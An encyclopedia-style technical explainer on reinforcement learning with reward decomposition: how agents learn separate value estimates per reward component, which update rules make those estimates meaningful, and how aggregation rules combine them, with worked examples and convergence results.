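# Reinforcement learning with a separate value estimate for each reward component

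## How an agent learns one value per reward component and combines them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after every action. Designers often calculate it by adding up several parts, but an ordinary agent receives only the sum. In the video game Dota 2, for instance, the reward used for training is the sum of more than ten quantities, including net worth, kills and deaths.

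Some agents receive the parts of the reward separately. They learn one estimate of future reward for each part and combine the estimates to pick an action. Researchers build such agents partly because each part may be easier to learn than the whole, and partly because the separate estimates seem to explain the agent's choices. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) argues for keeping the parts separate, using the example of a car that swerves in a racing game. A single total does not show whether the car swerved to get nearer the goal or to avoid an obstacle. Whether the separate estimates actually give the reason depends on how the agent learned them.

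### The basic terms, with a small example

Suppose an agent is landing a spacecraft on a pad. A state describes the situation at one moment, which here is whether the craft is high or low. The agent has two actions, firing the engine and coasting. The reward has two components, a landing bonus and a fuel penalty. Firing always subtracts 10 points. From the high state, either action takes the craft to the low state. From the low state, firing lands the craft safely and earns a bonus of 100, while coasting leads to a hard landing that earns nothing.

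A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "coast when high, fire when low"; it may also give probabilities instead of a fixed choice. The discount factor, written $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: a reward $n$ steps away counts for $\gamma^n$ times its face value. The Q-value of an action is then the discounted future reward to expect after taking that action in the current state and following a stated policy $\pi$ from there on:

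$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a,\;\pi\right]$$

The formula uses the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ because both the world and the policy may involve chance. The first action $a$ need not be the one the policy would pick, so Q-values are useful for comparing actions. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the policy above, coasting in the high state has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × (100 − 10) = 81. Firing there burns fuel for no benefit and has a Q-value of 71. A greedy agent always takes the action with the largest Q-value, so it coasts.

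Real test problems have more components. Lunar Lander, a small simulation that several research groups use, gives 100 points for a safe landing and deducts 100 for a crash. Juozapaitis and colleagues also use separate fuel penalties for the main engine and the side engines, and four separate shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that a designer adds to guide learning. These concern the craft's angle, whether its legs touch the ground, its distance from the pad and its speed.

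### Why the component values add up

Suppose the total reward is the sum of its components, $R = \sum_c R_c$, and let $Q_c^{\pi}$ be the Q-value that counts component $c$ alone. For any one fixed policy, the component values add up exactly to the total value:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_c R_c(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

$$\phantom{Q^{\pi}(s,a)} = \sum_c \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_c(s_t,a_t)\right] = \sum_c Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$$

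The second line follows from the first by linearity of expectation, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the parts depend on each other. In the example, coasting in the high state has a landing value of 0.9 × 100 = 90 and a fuel value of 0.9 × (−10) = −9, for a total of 81. Firing has a landing value of 90 and a fuel value of −10 − 9 = −19, for a total of 71. The landing values are equal, so the 10-point preference for coasting comes entirely from fuel, which cannot be seen from the totals alone.

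In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) prove a slightly more general version, in which each component has a weight $w_c$ and $Q^{\pi} = \sum_c w_c Q_c^{\pi}$. The component values don't include the weights, so a designer can change the weights and re-evaluate the same policy without relearning anything. The components can be as complicated as the designer likes, but they must be combined as a weighted sum.

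Every term in the sum must refer to the same policy and the same discount factor. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, but maxima don't add in this way, so the argument fails if each component value assumes its own best policy. The identity also doesn't determine which components to use. It holds even for a split that groups half the landing bonus with the fuel cost. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) note that a reward function has infinitely many decompositions, and they recommend one in which each component depends on only a few features of the state, since that makes the values easy to learn. Juozapaitis and colleagues want components that mean something to a person, and a split can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other.

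### Shared layers, heads and an aggregator

In a small problem, the agent can store each component's values in a table. Larger problems need a neural network, usually with lower layers that all components share and a separate head for each component, which has one output per action. The aggregator uses the outputs of all the heads to choose a single action. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) defines it as any function from the full set of component values to an action, which allows voting schemes, but nearly all the work in this field adds the values for each action, sometimes with weights, and takes the action with the largest sum.

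Van Seijen and colleagues built a network with this layout for a game in which an agent collects fruit on a 10 × 10 grid. Fruit can appear in ten locations, five of which hold a fruit in any one round, and each location is a reward component. The network has 110 binary inputs, a hidden layer of 250 units, and ten heads, each with four outputs, one for each direction of movement. A final layer with fixed weights of 1 adds up the heads' outputs for each direction.

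The same network layout can also serve as an ordinary deep Q-network (DQN), the standard method that learns one total value. Van Seijen and colleagues' Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) measures the training error at each head, against that head's own reward component. DQN measures the error after summing the heads' outputs, so raising one output by 50 and lowering another by 50 would leave the error unchanged, and the individual outputs would have no fixed meaning.

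Using a separate learner for each reward component can also reduce the number of states each learner must handle. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, describe a rabbit that must find food and avoid a wolf on a 5 × 5 grid. The positions of the rabbit, food and wolf make 25³ = 15,625 states. A learner that deals only with food, or only with the wolf, has 25² = 625 states.

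When actions are continuous, such as the exact thrust of an engine, the agent cannot list every action and compare the sums. Instead, it usually has a separate policy network, and the part that estimates values is called the critic. MacGlashan and colleagues give the critic one output per component, update each output with that component's reward, and add the outputs before adjusting the policy.

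### Four learning targets

A head learns from single steps. The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives a reward $r_c$ for each component and arrives in state $s'$. Each head then shifts its old estimate a little toward a target $y_c$:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,y_c$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The target consists of the reward just received plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. Nobody has observed what comes next, so the head's current estimate for $s'$ has to stand in for it, and reading off that estimate requires some assumption about the next action. Four assumptions are in use:

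$$\text{own-greedy:}\quad y_c = r_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a')$$

$$\text{combined-greedy:}\quad y_c = r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^{+}),\qquad a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_k Q_k(s',a')$$

$$\text{random-policy:}\quad y_c = r_c + \frac{\gamma}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{a'} Q_c(s',a')$$

$$\text{on-policy (Sarsa):}\quad y_c = r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a_{t+1})$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions and $a_{t+1}$ is the action the agent actually takes next, which may be a random action taken to explore.

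HRA usually uses the own-greedy update, though van Seijen and colleagues also tried the random-policy update. Juozapaitis and colleagues use the combined-greedy update in drQ (decomposed reward Q-learning), which they adapted from an algorithm for teams of agents. They write HRA, drQ and a Sarsa variant as a single procedure in which only the line that sets $a'$ changes. Laroche and colleagues call the own-greedy update egocentric, the combined-greedy update empathic and the random-policy update agnostic. RD², a later system built for performance rather than explanation, also uses the combined-greedy rule, picking the next action by the sum of the component values. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares its target with HRA's.

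The lander example shows how much this line affects the learned values. In the low state, firing has a landing value of 100 and a fuel value of −10, and coasting has zero for both. The table gives the values that each update eventually produces for coasting in the high state. The Sarsa values are for an agent that picks an action at random one time in ten.

| Update | Assumed action in the low state | Landing head | Fuel head | Sum |
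|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-greedy | fire for landing, coast for fuel | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Combined-greedy | fire | 90 | −9 | 81 |
| Random-policy | fire or coast, equally likely | 45 | −4.5 | 40.5 |
| Sarsa | fire 95% of the time | 85.5 | −8.55 | 76.95 |

The choice of update determines which policy a head's value describes. The combined-greedy row describes the flight that the greedy agent will make. The random-policy row correctly describes a craft that chooses its actions at random near the ground, and the identity from the previous section holds for it, but the greedy agent will not fly that way. The Sarsa row describes the agent as it behaved in training, including its exploration. Juozapaitis and colleagues object to Sarsa for this reason, because users normally switch exploration off once training ends. They add that exploring less does not solve the problem, since an explanation also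 needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent has to try those actions to learn their values.

In the own-greedy row, the landing head's estimate is based on firing the engine and the fuel head's estimate is based on leaving it off. No flight can do both, so the sum of 90 is more than any policy can earn.

Yet all four agents fly identically, because each sum favours coasting by 10 points in the high state and favours firing in the low state. Watching the landings is therefore not enough to tell which update produced the values. Someone reading the own-greedy values would conclude that the agent expects to land without using fuel. In other tasks, the inflated sum also changes behaviour. It can make staying put look better than reaching any goal, a situation that Laroche and colleagues call an attractor.

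### General value functions

A head predicts one component of the task's reward. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, extended the same machinery to signals that need have nothing to do with the task. Their general value function (GVF) is a Q-value with four ingredients left open:

$$q(s,a;\pi,\gamma,r,z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r(S_k) + z(S_T)\;\middle|\;S_t=s,\;A_t=a,\;\pi,\;\gamma\right]$$

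The designer chooses a policy $\pi$, a pseudo-reward $r$ that is summed until stopping, a terminal reward $z$, and a function $\gamma$ that gives the probability of continuing after each state and so determines the stopping time $T$. A constant $\gamma$ with $z = 0$ gives ordinary discounting. Together, the four functions define a question about the future. With $r = 1$ and $z = 0$, for example, the question is how many more moves a game will last. In another of Sutton and colleagues' examples, a runner's spouse may care more about when the runner gets home for dinner than about when the race ends, and can set $\gamma$ so that $T$ is the time the runner gets home.

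Horde is a large collection of such learners, called demons, which Sutton and colleagues ran on a mobile robot. All the demons learn at once from the robot's behaviour, even though it seldom matches the policy that any one demon evaluates. A prediction demon evaluates a given policy, while a control demon evaluates the policy that is greedy for its own values. A random-policy head is therefore a prediction demon and an own-greedy head is a control demon, each with a reward component as its pseudo-reward. A combined-greedy head is closest to a prediction demon that evaluates the aggregator's policy, except that this policy keeps changing while the heads learn.

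A robot may hold thousands of accurate GVF predictions that have no effect on what it does, because the definition of a GVF doesn't include a way to turn predictions into a decision. To control the robot, the GVFs need an aggregator that uses their values to choose actions. Van Seijen and colleagues used one this way in a version of the fruit game. They trained one GVF for reaching each of the ten locations, whether or not a fruit lay there. If a location held a fruit, its head copied the values of the matching GVF; otherwise, the head output zeros. The aggregator then summed the heads' outputs as before.

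### Where the designs came from

The basic idea predates deep learning. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, put several learners inside one simulated house robot, each with its own reward for a task such as putting out fires or picking up dirt. All of them learned from every step by own-greedy updates, but in his W-learning method they competed for control, and the robot took the action of whichever learner would lose the most if its action were not chosen. He developed the work into a Cambridge dissertation, *Action selection methods using reinforcement learning* (1997). Two papers in 2003 added the learners' values instead. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, sent every learner's Q-values to an arbitrator that chose the action with the highest sum, and found that Sarsa updates lead to the best overall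 policy while own-greedy updates do not. Sprague and Ballard (2003), in *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)*, were concerned that policies learned separately may work badly when combined, and developed a method that Simpkins and Isbell regard as equivalent to Q-decomposition. Horde followed in 2011. HRA built on it in 2017, gave up the guarantee of an optimal policy in exchange for values that are easier to learn, and beat human scores at Ms. Pac-Man. Until then the aim had mostly been better or faster learning. In 2019 Juozapaitis and colleagues used the same decomposition to explain an agent's choices to people, which requires each head's value to be accurate even when the agent already picks the right action.

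## Mathematical results on what each component value measures

Each update makes a different assumption about later actions, so each needs its own proof of what the heads learn and whether their values add up to a return the agent can achieve. Nearly all the theorems concern agents that store every value in a table and never stop trying every action in every state.

### Why own-greedy heads overestimate

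An own-greedy head runs ordinary Q-learning on a single reward component. Q-learning can work out the value of one policy while the agent follows another, so it doesn't matter that the aggregator picks the actions. Laroche and colleagues restate a theorem to this effect from van Seijen and colleagues. For any fixed aggregator, every head converges, provided that the head's current input and the agent's action are enough to give the odds of its next input. Each head ends up with

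$$Q_c^{*}(s,a) = \max_{\pi} Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$$

which is the most of component $c$ that any policy could collect. This is a correct answer to a narrow question. In the lander example, a landing value of 90 means that a pilot who cared about nothing except landing could expect 90.

The error comes from adding such answers together. Let $\pi^{*}$ be the best policy for the total reward. Its total value is the sum of its component values, and none of those can be larger than the best possible value for that component:

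$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c^{\pi^{*}}(s,a) \;\le\; \sum_c Q_c^{*}(s,a)$$

The two sides are equal only if a single policy is best for every component at once. Laroche and colleagues locate the problem in the learning target, where the own-greedy update puts a sum of maxima in place of a maximum of sums:

$$\sum_c \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a') \;\ge\; \max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

The left side evaluates each head at the next action with the highest value for that head, while the right side evaluates all the heads at the same next action. The two sides are equal when the same action is best for every head, and the gap between them grows as the heads differ more over which action is best.

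*Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the maximum and the sum can be swapped exactly for teams in which each agent has its own value function and picks its own action. Two robots, for example, can go to two places at once. Own-greedy heads produce the values that would be right for such a team, but they share a single agent that can take only one action at a time.

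An overestimate need not lead to a bad choice. In the lander example, the own-greedy sums for coasting and firing are both 9 points too high, so coasting still scores higher by the correct margin. Van Seijen and colleagues knew that the own-greedy sum differs from the true optimal value. They call a training target consistent if acting greedily on it gives an optimal policy, and semi-consistent if it gives a good but suboptimal policy. The own-greedy sum is generally not consistent. Juozapaitis and colleagues go further, saying that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily bad even after unlimited training and that the values can mislead anyone who reads them as an explanation.

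The harm depends on whether the overestimate is larger for some actions than for others. It is usually larger for actions that postpone the choice between goals, because the heads still favor different goals afterward, whereas committing to one goal removes that conflict.

### An agent that never picks a goal

Laroche and colleagues show this with a single-decision problem. The agent can go to goal 1, go to goal 2 or stay where it is. Reaching either goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Each goal has its own head, and the discount factor is 0.9. The table compares own-greedy heads with combined-greedy heads, for an aggregator that breaks ties in favour of goal 1. Each pair gives the goal-1 head's value, then the goal-2 head's.

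| Action | Own-greedy heads | Sum | Combined-greedy heads | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to goal 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Go to goal 2 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Stay put | 0.9 and 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 and 0 | 0.9 |

With own-greedy heads, each head's target for staying put is calculated as if the agent will go straight to that head's goal on the next step. After one step of discounting, each head's value for staying is 0.9. The sum is 1.8, which is higher than the 1 available from either goal, so the agent stays. Its state and the values are the same at every later step, so it stays forever and earns nothing.

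Combined-greedy heads both use the aggregator's next action, which is to go to goal 1. The goal-2 head's value for staying is therefore zero. Staying is worth 0.9 in total and going is worth 1, so the agent goes.

For goals worth $r_1$ and $r_2$, the own-greedy agent is stuck whenever $\gamma(r_1+r_2)$ is larger than both $r_1$ and $r_2$. Laroche and colleagues compare the agent to Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical puzzle that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it cannot decide between food and water. They point out that the comparison is loose, because the agent's problem doesn't come from a tie. If the second goal is worth only 0.5, staying still scores 1.35 and going to the first goal scores 1. Adding randomness to the agent's choices doesn't help either, because staying still has the highest value.

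Adding components lowers the discount factor above which the agent gets stuck. With $n$ such goals, each worth 1, staying scores $n\gamma$, so the agent gets stuck when $\gamma$ exceeds $1/n$. With ten goals, it gets stuck even at a discount factor of 0.2.

### Attractors

The agent can also get stuck when no goal ends the episode. In another example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent on a grid stands with a wall to its south and one fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. It cannot move diagonally. Each fruit is worth 1, and since the agent eats it on its second move, a head values the direct route at $\gamma$. Walking into the wall wastes one step and leaves all three fruits as near as before, so each head gives it $\gamma^2$. A step north brings the agent closer to the northern fruit and takes it one step further from the other two:

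$$\text{south (wall):}\quad 3\gamma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{north, east or west:}\quad \gamma + 2\gamma^3$$

Bumping into the wall scores higher than stepping toward a fruit if $3\gamma^2 > \gamma + 2\gamma^3$. This rearranges to $(2\gamma-1)(\gamma-1) < 0$, which holds for every $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the scores are 2.43 for the wall and about 2.36 for the step. On open floor, the agent can actually do no better than eating the fruits on moves 2, 6 and 10, which is worth about 1.88, or 1.69 if it first bumps into the wall. Both own-greedy scores are therefore too high, by 0.74 for the wall and 0.48 for the step, and the difference is enough to reverse the choice.

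Laroche and colleagues define an attractor as a state $x$ in which

$$\max_{a} \sum_c Q_c^{*}(x,a) \;<\; \gamma \sum_c \max_{a} Q_c^{*}(x,a)$$

They also allow a weight on each component. The right-hand side is the own-greedy value of standing still for one step. The maximum on the left must exclude standing still, because otherwise the left side would be at least as large as the right and the strict inequality could never hold. By their Theorem 2, $x$ is then an attractor exactly when own-greedy heads would make the agent stay in $x$ if standing still were an available action.

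An agent may be unable to stay still in an attractor. If the two-goal problem had no waiting action, for example, the agent would have to pick a goal, and the attractor would do no harm. But an agent can also wander among a set of attractors without ever reaching a goal, so looking only for motionless agents would miss some failures.

Two further theorems give conditions that rule attractors out. Theorem 3 requires every head to be "progressive", which means that no action is worse for its component than losing one turn:

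$$Q_c^{*}(x,a) \;\ge\; \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c^{*}(x,a') \qquad \text{for every state } x \text{ and action } a$$

Adding the inequality over all the heads proves that every action's sum is at least the value of standing still. Laroche and colleagues suggest that scheduling problems meet the condition, because work on one task does not change the others. Both examples above fail it. Going to goal 1 gives the goal-2 head a value of 0, while losing a turn would give it 0.9. A step north gives the eastern fruit a value of $\gamma^3$, while losing a turn would give it $\gamma^2$. Navigation problems generally fail the condition because moving toward one place usually means moving away from another.

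Theorem 4 covers some navigation problems by limiting the discount factor. It applies if moves have certain outcomes, if the agent can undo any move with one further move, and if no reward is negative. There is then no attractor as long as

$$\gamma \le \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. To see why, group the heads by their favourite action in state $x$ and let $G_a$ be the summed value of the heads that favour $a$. Call the action with the largest group $b$. If the agent takes $b$, the heads in that group keep their full value. For every other head, the agent could undo the move on the next turn, which costs two steps, so these heads keep at least $\gamma^2$ of their value. Leaving is therefore worth at least $G_b + \gamma^2 \sum_{a\ne b} G_a$, and staying is worth $\gamma G_b + \gamma \sum_{a\ne b} G_a$. Subtracting one from the other and dividing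 by $1-\gamma$ shows that leaving is at least as good whenever

$$G_b \;\ge\; \gamma \sum_{a \ne b} G_a$$

There are at most $|\mathcal{A}|-1$ other groups and none is larger than $G_b$, so the theorem follows. The same count explains the threshold in the fruit example. With four directions, the theorem guarantees safety only up to $\gamma = 1/3$, but the agent is safe up to 1/2 because no head's best action is to move into the wall, which leaves only two other groups.

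With a discount factor as low as $\gamma = 1/3$, a fruit ten steps away counts for about one twenty-thousandth of its full value, so a small error in the estimates is enough to hide it. The condition on negative rewards also excludes any task with something to avoid, such as a ghost or a crash. An agent without attractors keeps making progress toward its goals, but it may still take a poor route.

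### Random-policy heads

When every head uses the random-policy update, they all evaluate the same policy, so the identity for a fixed policy applies. Van Seijen and colleagues prove that the heads' values add up exactly to the total value of acting at random. The target contains no maximum, so there is no error from swapping a maximum with the sum, and Laroche and colleagues conclude that attractors cannot occur. In the two-goal problem, each head gives staying a value of about 0.43. The sum, 0.86, is below 1, so the agent goes to a goal.

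However, the agent takes the action with the largest sum of component values rather than acting at random, and the only guarantee is that this does at least as well as random behaviour. The difference between acting this way and acting at random matters a great deal near danger. Laroche and colleagues mention that such an agent would avoid crossing a bridge.

Suppose the agent can walk away for a reward of 0 or step onto a short bridge, where it has three actions. Going forward reaches the other side and gives a reward of 10, while stepping left or right leads to a fall and a reward of −10. All three end the episode. Under random behaviour, the goal component has a value of 10/3 on the bridge and the fall component has a value of −20/3. With $\gamma = 0.9$, stepping onto the bridge therefore has a goal value of 3 and a fall value of −6. The total is −3, so an agent that chooses by total value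 walks away. If the same agent were placed on the bridge, it would compare 10 with −10 and go forward. For an agent that always goes forward on the bridge, the correct values of stepping on are 9 for the goal and 0 for the fall.

The fall value of −6 is exact, but it measures the risk to an agent that moves at random, not the risk to this agent. It still correctly explains why this agent refuses to step onto the bridge, because the aggregator adds −6 to the score for that action.

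### Sarsa heads

The oldest guarantee in this line of work is the one that Russell and Zimdars gave for Sarsa heads, which lead the agent to the best overall policy. It follows from adding up the targets. Every Sarsa head uses the agent's actual next action $a_{t+1}$, so

$$\sum_c y_c = \sum_c r_c + \gamma \sum_c Q_c(s',a_{t+1}) = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{t+1})$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary Sarsa target for the total reward. The summed heads therefore learn exactly what a single Sarsa learner would, and the same convergence theorem applies under the same conditions. Sarsa reaches the optimal policy only if exploration gradually fades out while the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often. With a fixed rate of exploration, as Juozapaitis and colleagues describe, the agent approaches the best policy among those that explore at that rate, and each head converges to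 its component's value under that policy.

In the two-goal problem, an agent that picks a random action one time in ten would give staying put a goal-1 value of about 0.87 and a goal-2 value of about 0.03. The goal-2 value is above 0 because the agent sometimes reaches goal 2 through random actions during training. Once exploration is turned off, the agent never goes there, so the correct value is 0. The error is small here, but it is larger where a random action has worse consequences, as on the bridge.

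### Combined-greedy heads and the total value

The combined-greedy update replaces Sarsa's actual next action with the aggregator's favourite, $a^{+}$. Adding up the targets now gives

$$\sum_c y_c = r + \gamma \sum_c Q_c(s',a^{+}) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

because $a^{+}$ is by definition the action that maximises the sum. This is the ordinary Q-learning target. Laroche and colleagues use the same step in their Theorem 5: if all heads receive the full state, combined-greedy heads converge to the optimal policy for the total reward. Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a broader version in which each head may store its values on a transformed scale, such as a logarithmic one. Their proof reduces the summed heads to Q-learning with an error term that dies away.

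If the heads use tables, start with values that sum to those of an ordinary Q-learner, and share its learning rate, their sum equals the ordinary learner's estimate after every update. The agent gains a breakdown of its values but doesn't learn any faster. In *Decomposing the Bellman Equation in Reinforcement Learning*, Romoff (2021) studied when several kinds of decomposition differ from ordinary learning, and found that giving each part its own learning rate breaks the equivalence.

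### Why the components need a separate proof

The total value can be correct even when the component values are wrong, because the errors of two heads can cancel out. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore also needed to show that each head converges to its own component's value under the optimal policy, which the standard proofs for Q-learning don't establish.

Those proofs show that the update of a whole table is a contraction, which means that applying it to any two tables reduces the largest difference between them to at most $\gamma$ times what it was. Repeating a contraction makes every starting table converge to the same table. The update of the total value is a contraction, but the update of a single component isn't, because it depends on the other heads through $a^{+}$.

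The two-goal problem shows how far the update for a single head can be from a contraction. Suppose that during training the goal-1 head correctly values goal 1 at 1, while the goal-2 head still values goal 2 at 0.99. The aggregator prefers goal 1, so the goal-1 head's target for staying put is 0.9. If the goal-2 head's estimate then rises by 0.02, to 1.01, the aggregator prefers goal 2, and the goal-1 head's target for staying put drops to 0. Under a contraction, that target could have changed by at most 0.018. The target for the total rises only from 0.9 to 0.909.

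Juozapaitis and colleagues get round this by showing that a contraction does appear after a finite number of updates. The total values converge regardless of what the components do. Once their errors are smaller than half the gap between the best and second-best actions, $a^{+}$ stops changing and equals the optimal action. From then on each head evaluates a fixed policy, and evaluating a fixed policy is a contraction whose end point is the correct component value. Their theorem for drQ says that, with probability one and for every component, state and action,

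$$Q_c^{t}(s,a) \;\to\; Q_c^{\pi^{*}}(s,a)$$

where $t$ counts the updates. The conditions are the usual ones for Q-learning: the agent updates every pair of state and action infinitely often, and the learning rates add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The theorem covers the actions that the agent rejects as well as those it takes.

The result refers to "the" optimal policy, but some problems have more than one. In the two-goal problem with equal goals, the value of staying put is 0.9 for goal 1 and 0 for goal 2 if ties go to goal 1, and the reverse if ties go to goal 2. The total is 0.9 either way, but its split between the goals depends on how the aggregator breaks ties. If the estimates for the two goals keep overtaking each other during training, the heads may never converge. An explanation that the agent waits "for the sake of goal 1" would then depend on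 how ties happened to be broken.

Fatemi and Tavakoli seem to contradict the theorem. They write that the value of a single channel, their word for a component, has no specific meaning such as the expected return from that channel's rewards, and that the values become meaningful only when added together. Their reason is that a channel uses the jointly chosen action, so it doesn't solve an equation of its own. During training this is right. A half-trained head mixes predictions from all the policies that the aggregator has favoured so far. In the limit it is too strong, at least when the heads store plain values, because the rule is then drQ with weights and each head does end up satisfying an equation for its component:

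$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',\pi^{*}(s'))\right]$$

Their warning still applies because training always stops before the limit. The theorem does not bound how long the components take to become accurate, and an agent can start choosing good actions long before they are.

Two later methods extend this way of interpreting component values. A reader cannot tell from a correct fuel value of −9 whether the agent will burn fuel once soon or several times later. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits the value by time, giving the expected outcome at each future step up to a chosen horizon. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) replace reward components with general value functions for features that people understand, such as the craft's future change in altitude,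 and let the agent learn how to combine them. These functions use the combined-greedy rule, so their values describe the agent's greedy policy.

The guarantee for this second design is weaker than drQ's. Lin and colleagues prove, for a version that uses tables, that the greedy policy converges to an optimal one and that each feature's value ends up within any chosen margin of the correct value. The agent must compute its targets from a frozen copy of the tables and refresh the copy only every $K$ updates, with $K$ large enough for the chosen margin. It is an open problem whether a stronger result holds for $K=1$, which would match ordinary Q-learning. The features must also be rich enough that any two actions with the same predicted features have the same total value. Reward components that add up to the reward always meet this condition, but features picked by hand may not.

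### Heads that receive only part of the state

The theorems for Sarsa and combined-greedy heads apply most reliably when every head receives the full state. However, much of the gain in learning speed comes from giving each head only the few features that its component depends on. Pac-Boy, a maze game that Laroche and colleagues use, has about $10^{28}$ states, counting the positions of the agent, two ghosts and up to 75 fruits. A head for one fruit receives only the agent's position and whether that fruit is still there, so it has 152 possible inputs.

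The target for a combined-greedy head cannot be computed from so little input, because it depends on the aggregator's next action, which in turn depends on ghosts and other fruits that are missing from the head's input. Laroche and colleagues write the next action predicted from that input as $\hat{f}_c(s')$. They show that the proof fails because these predictions can differ between heads, so the sum of the heads' values no longer contains the maximum of the total.

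Suppose the agent steps into the cell next to a fruit and eats the fruit on the following move, unless a ghost is close, in which case it flees and never returns. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the fruit component of that step is worth 0.9 without a ghost and 0 with one. If a ghost is close on one visit in five, a head whose input leaves out the ghosts will learn the average, 0.72, for both cases. This value is wrong in both, and it would fall if ghosts became more common.

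Own-greedy and random-policy heads avoid this difficulty because the next action in their targets depends only on the head's own values or on chance. Each can converge with a reduced input, as long as that input is enough to predict what happens to its component. However, these heads evaluate policies the agent doesn't follow. A head that evaluates the agent's actual policy generally needs an input that includes whatever that policy depends on.

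Papers differ somewhat on how strict this requirement is. Russell and Zimdars report that in some cases their heads can work with a much smaller set of states and actions. Laroche and colleagues describe the same work as limited to heads that receive everything, and object that Sprague and Ballard's Sarsa heads cannot estimate the agent's policy accurately from partial input. Both positions are defensible, because a reduced input does no harm if the head can still predict its own reward and the aggregator's choices that affect that reward. This would hold for a component that the agent's later actions cannot influence, but not for a fruit in a maze with ghosts, because the ghosts affect whether the agent goes for the fruit.

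Giving every head the full state doesn't restore the guarantees if the values come from a neural network. Lin and colleagues note that most combinations of Q-learning and function approximation, including DQN, have no general proof of convergence. For large problems, the theorems show that the combined-greedy rule has the right target values, but how close a trained network gets to them has to be measured. When Laroche and colleagues tested their predictions in Pac-Boy, their combined-greedy heads converged in every run despite the partial input, but a head can converge to a wrong value, such as 0.72.

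## Mathematical results on rules for combining the components

Even if every head gives the exact value of its component under the policy the agent follows, the aggregator still has to choose one action using several values for each. Any rule for doing this discards some of the information in these values, and a rule that suits one task can fail badly in another.

### What a sum leaves out

An aggregator that adds up the values ranks an action worth (5, 5) equally with an action worth (105, −95), because both total 10. This is correct if the total reward really is the sum of the components, since a point lost on one component then cancels a point gained on the other. A reader can see the large loss in the separate values, but it affected the agent's choice only through the total.

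The two actions differ in how sensitive their totals are to errors in the component values. If each value could be wrong by up to 5%, the first total lies between 9.5 and 10.5, while the second lies anywhere between 0 and 20. The second total is also more sensitive to the weights. Raising the weight on the second component by 10% changes the first total to 10.5 and the second to 0.5. This sensitivity is visible in the separate values but not in the totals.

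### Compromises that no weights select

Now suppose that an agent can choose between three options worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). A designer who cares about both components might want the third. No positive weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ will ever select it, because the larger of two weights is at least their average:

$$\max(10w_1,\,10w_2) \;\ge\; 5(w_1+w_2) \;>\; 4(w_1+w_2)$$

The left side is the score of the better extreme option, and the right side is the score of the compromise. A compromise worth (6, 6) would win as long as neither weight was more than 1.5 times the other. The dividing line is (5, 5), the average result of a coin toss between the extremes.

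The coin toss is also the best argument for maximizing the sum. An agent that faces the same decision many times and alternates between the extremes collects more of both components than one that always compromises. In a single decision, however, the toss yields nothing for one component, and a designer may prefer a guaranteed 4 for each.

Other formulas do select the compromise. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) lists several that researchers use to make sequential decisions fair to different people. The egalitarian rule maximises the smallest value, and the Nash rule maximises the product. A generalised Gini rule sorts the values and gives the smallest the most weight. The table compares some of these rules with the sum.

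| Option | Sum | Smallest value | Product | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

Products and square roots work only when no value is negative. They would fail for the lander's fuel component, which is never positive.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi provides a strong theoretical argument for summing the component values. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) applies it to reinforcement learning. The theorem assumes that each component's preferences and the combined preferences obey the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, and that the combined preferences are indifferent between two options whenever every component is. The combined value must then be a weighted sum of the component values, plus a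 constant.

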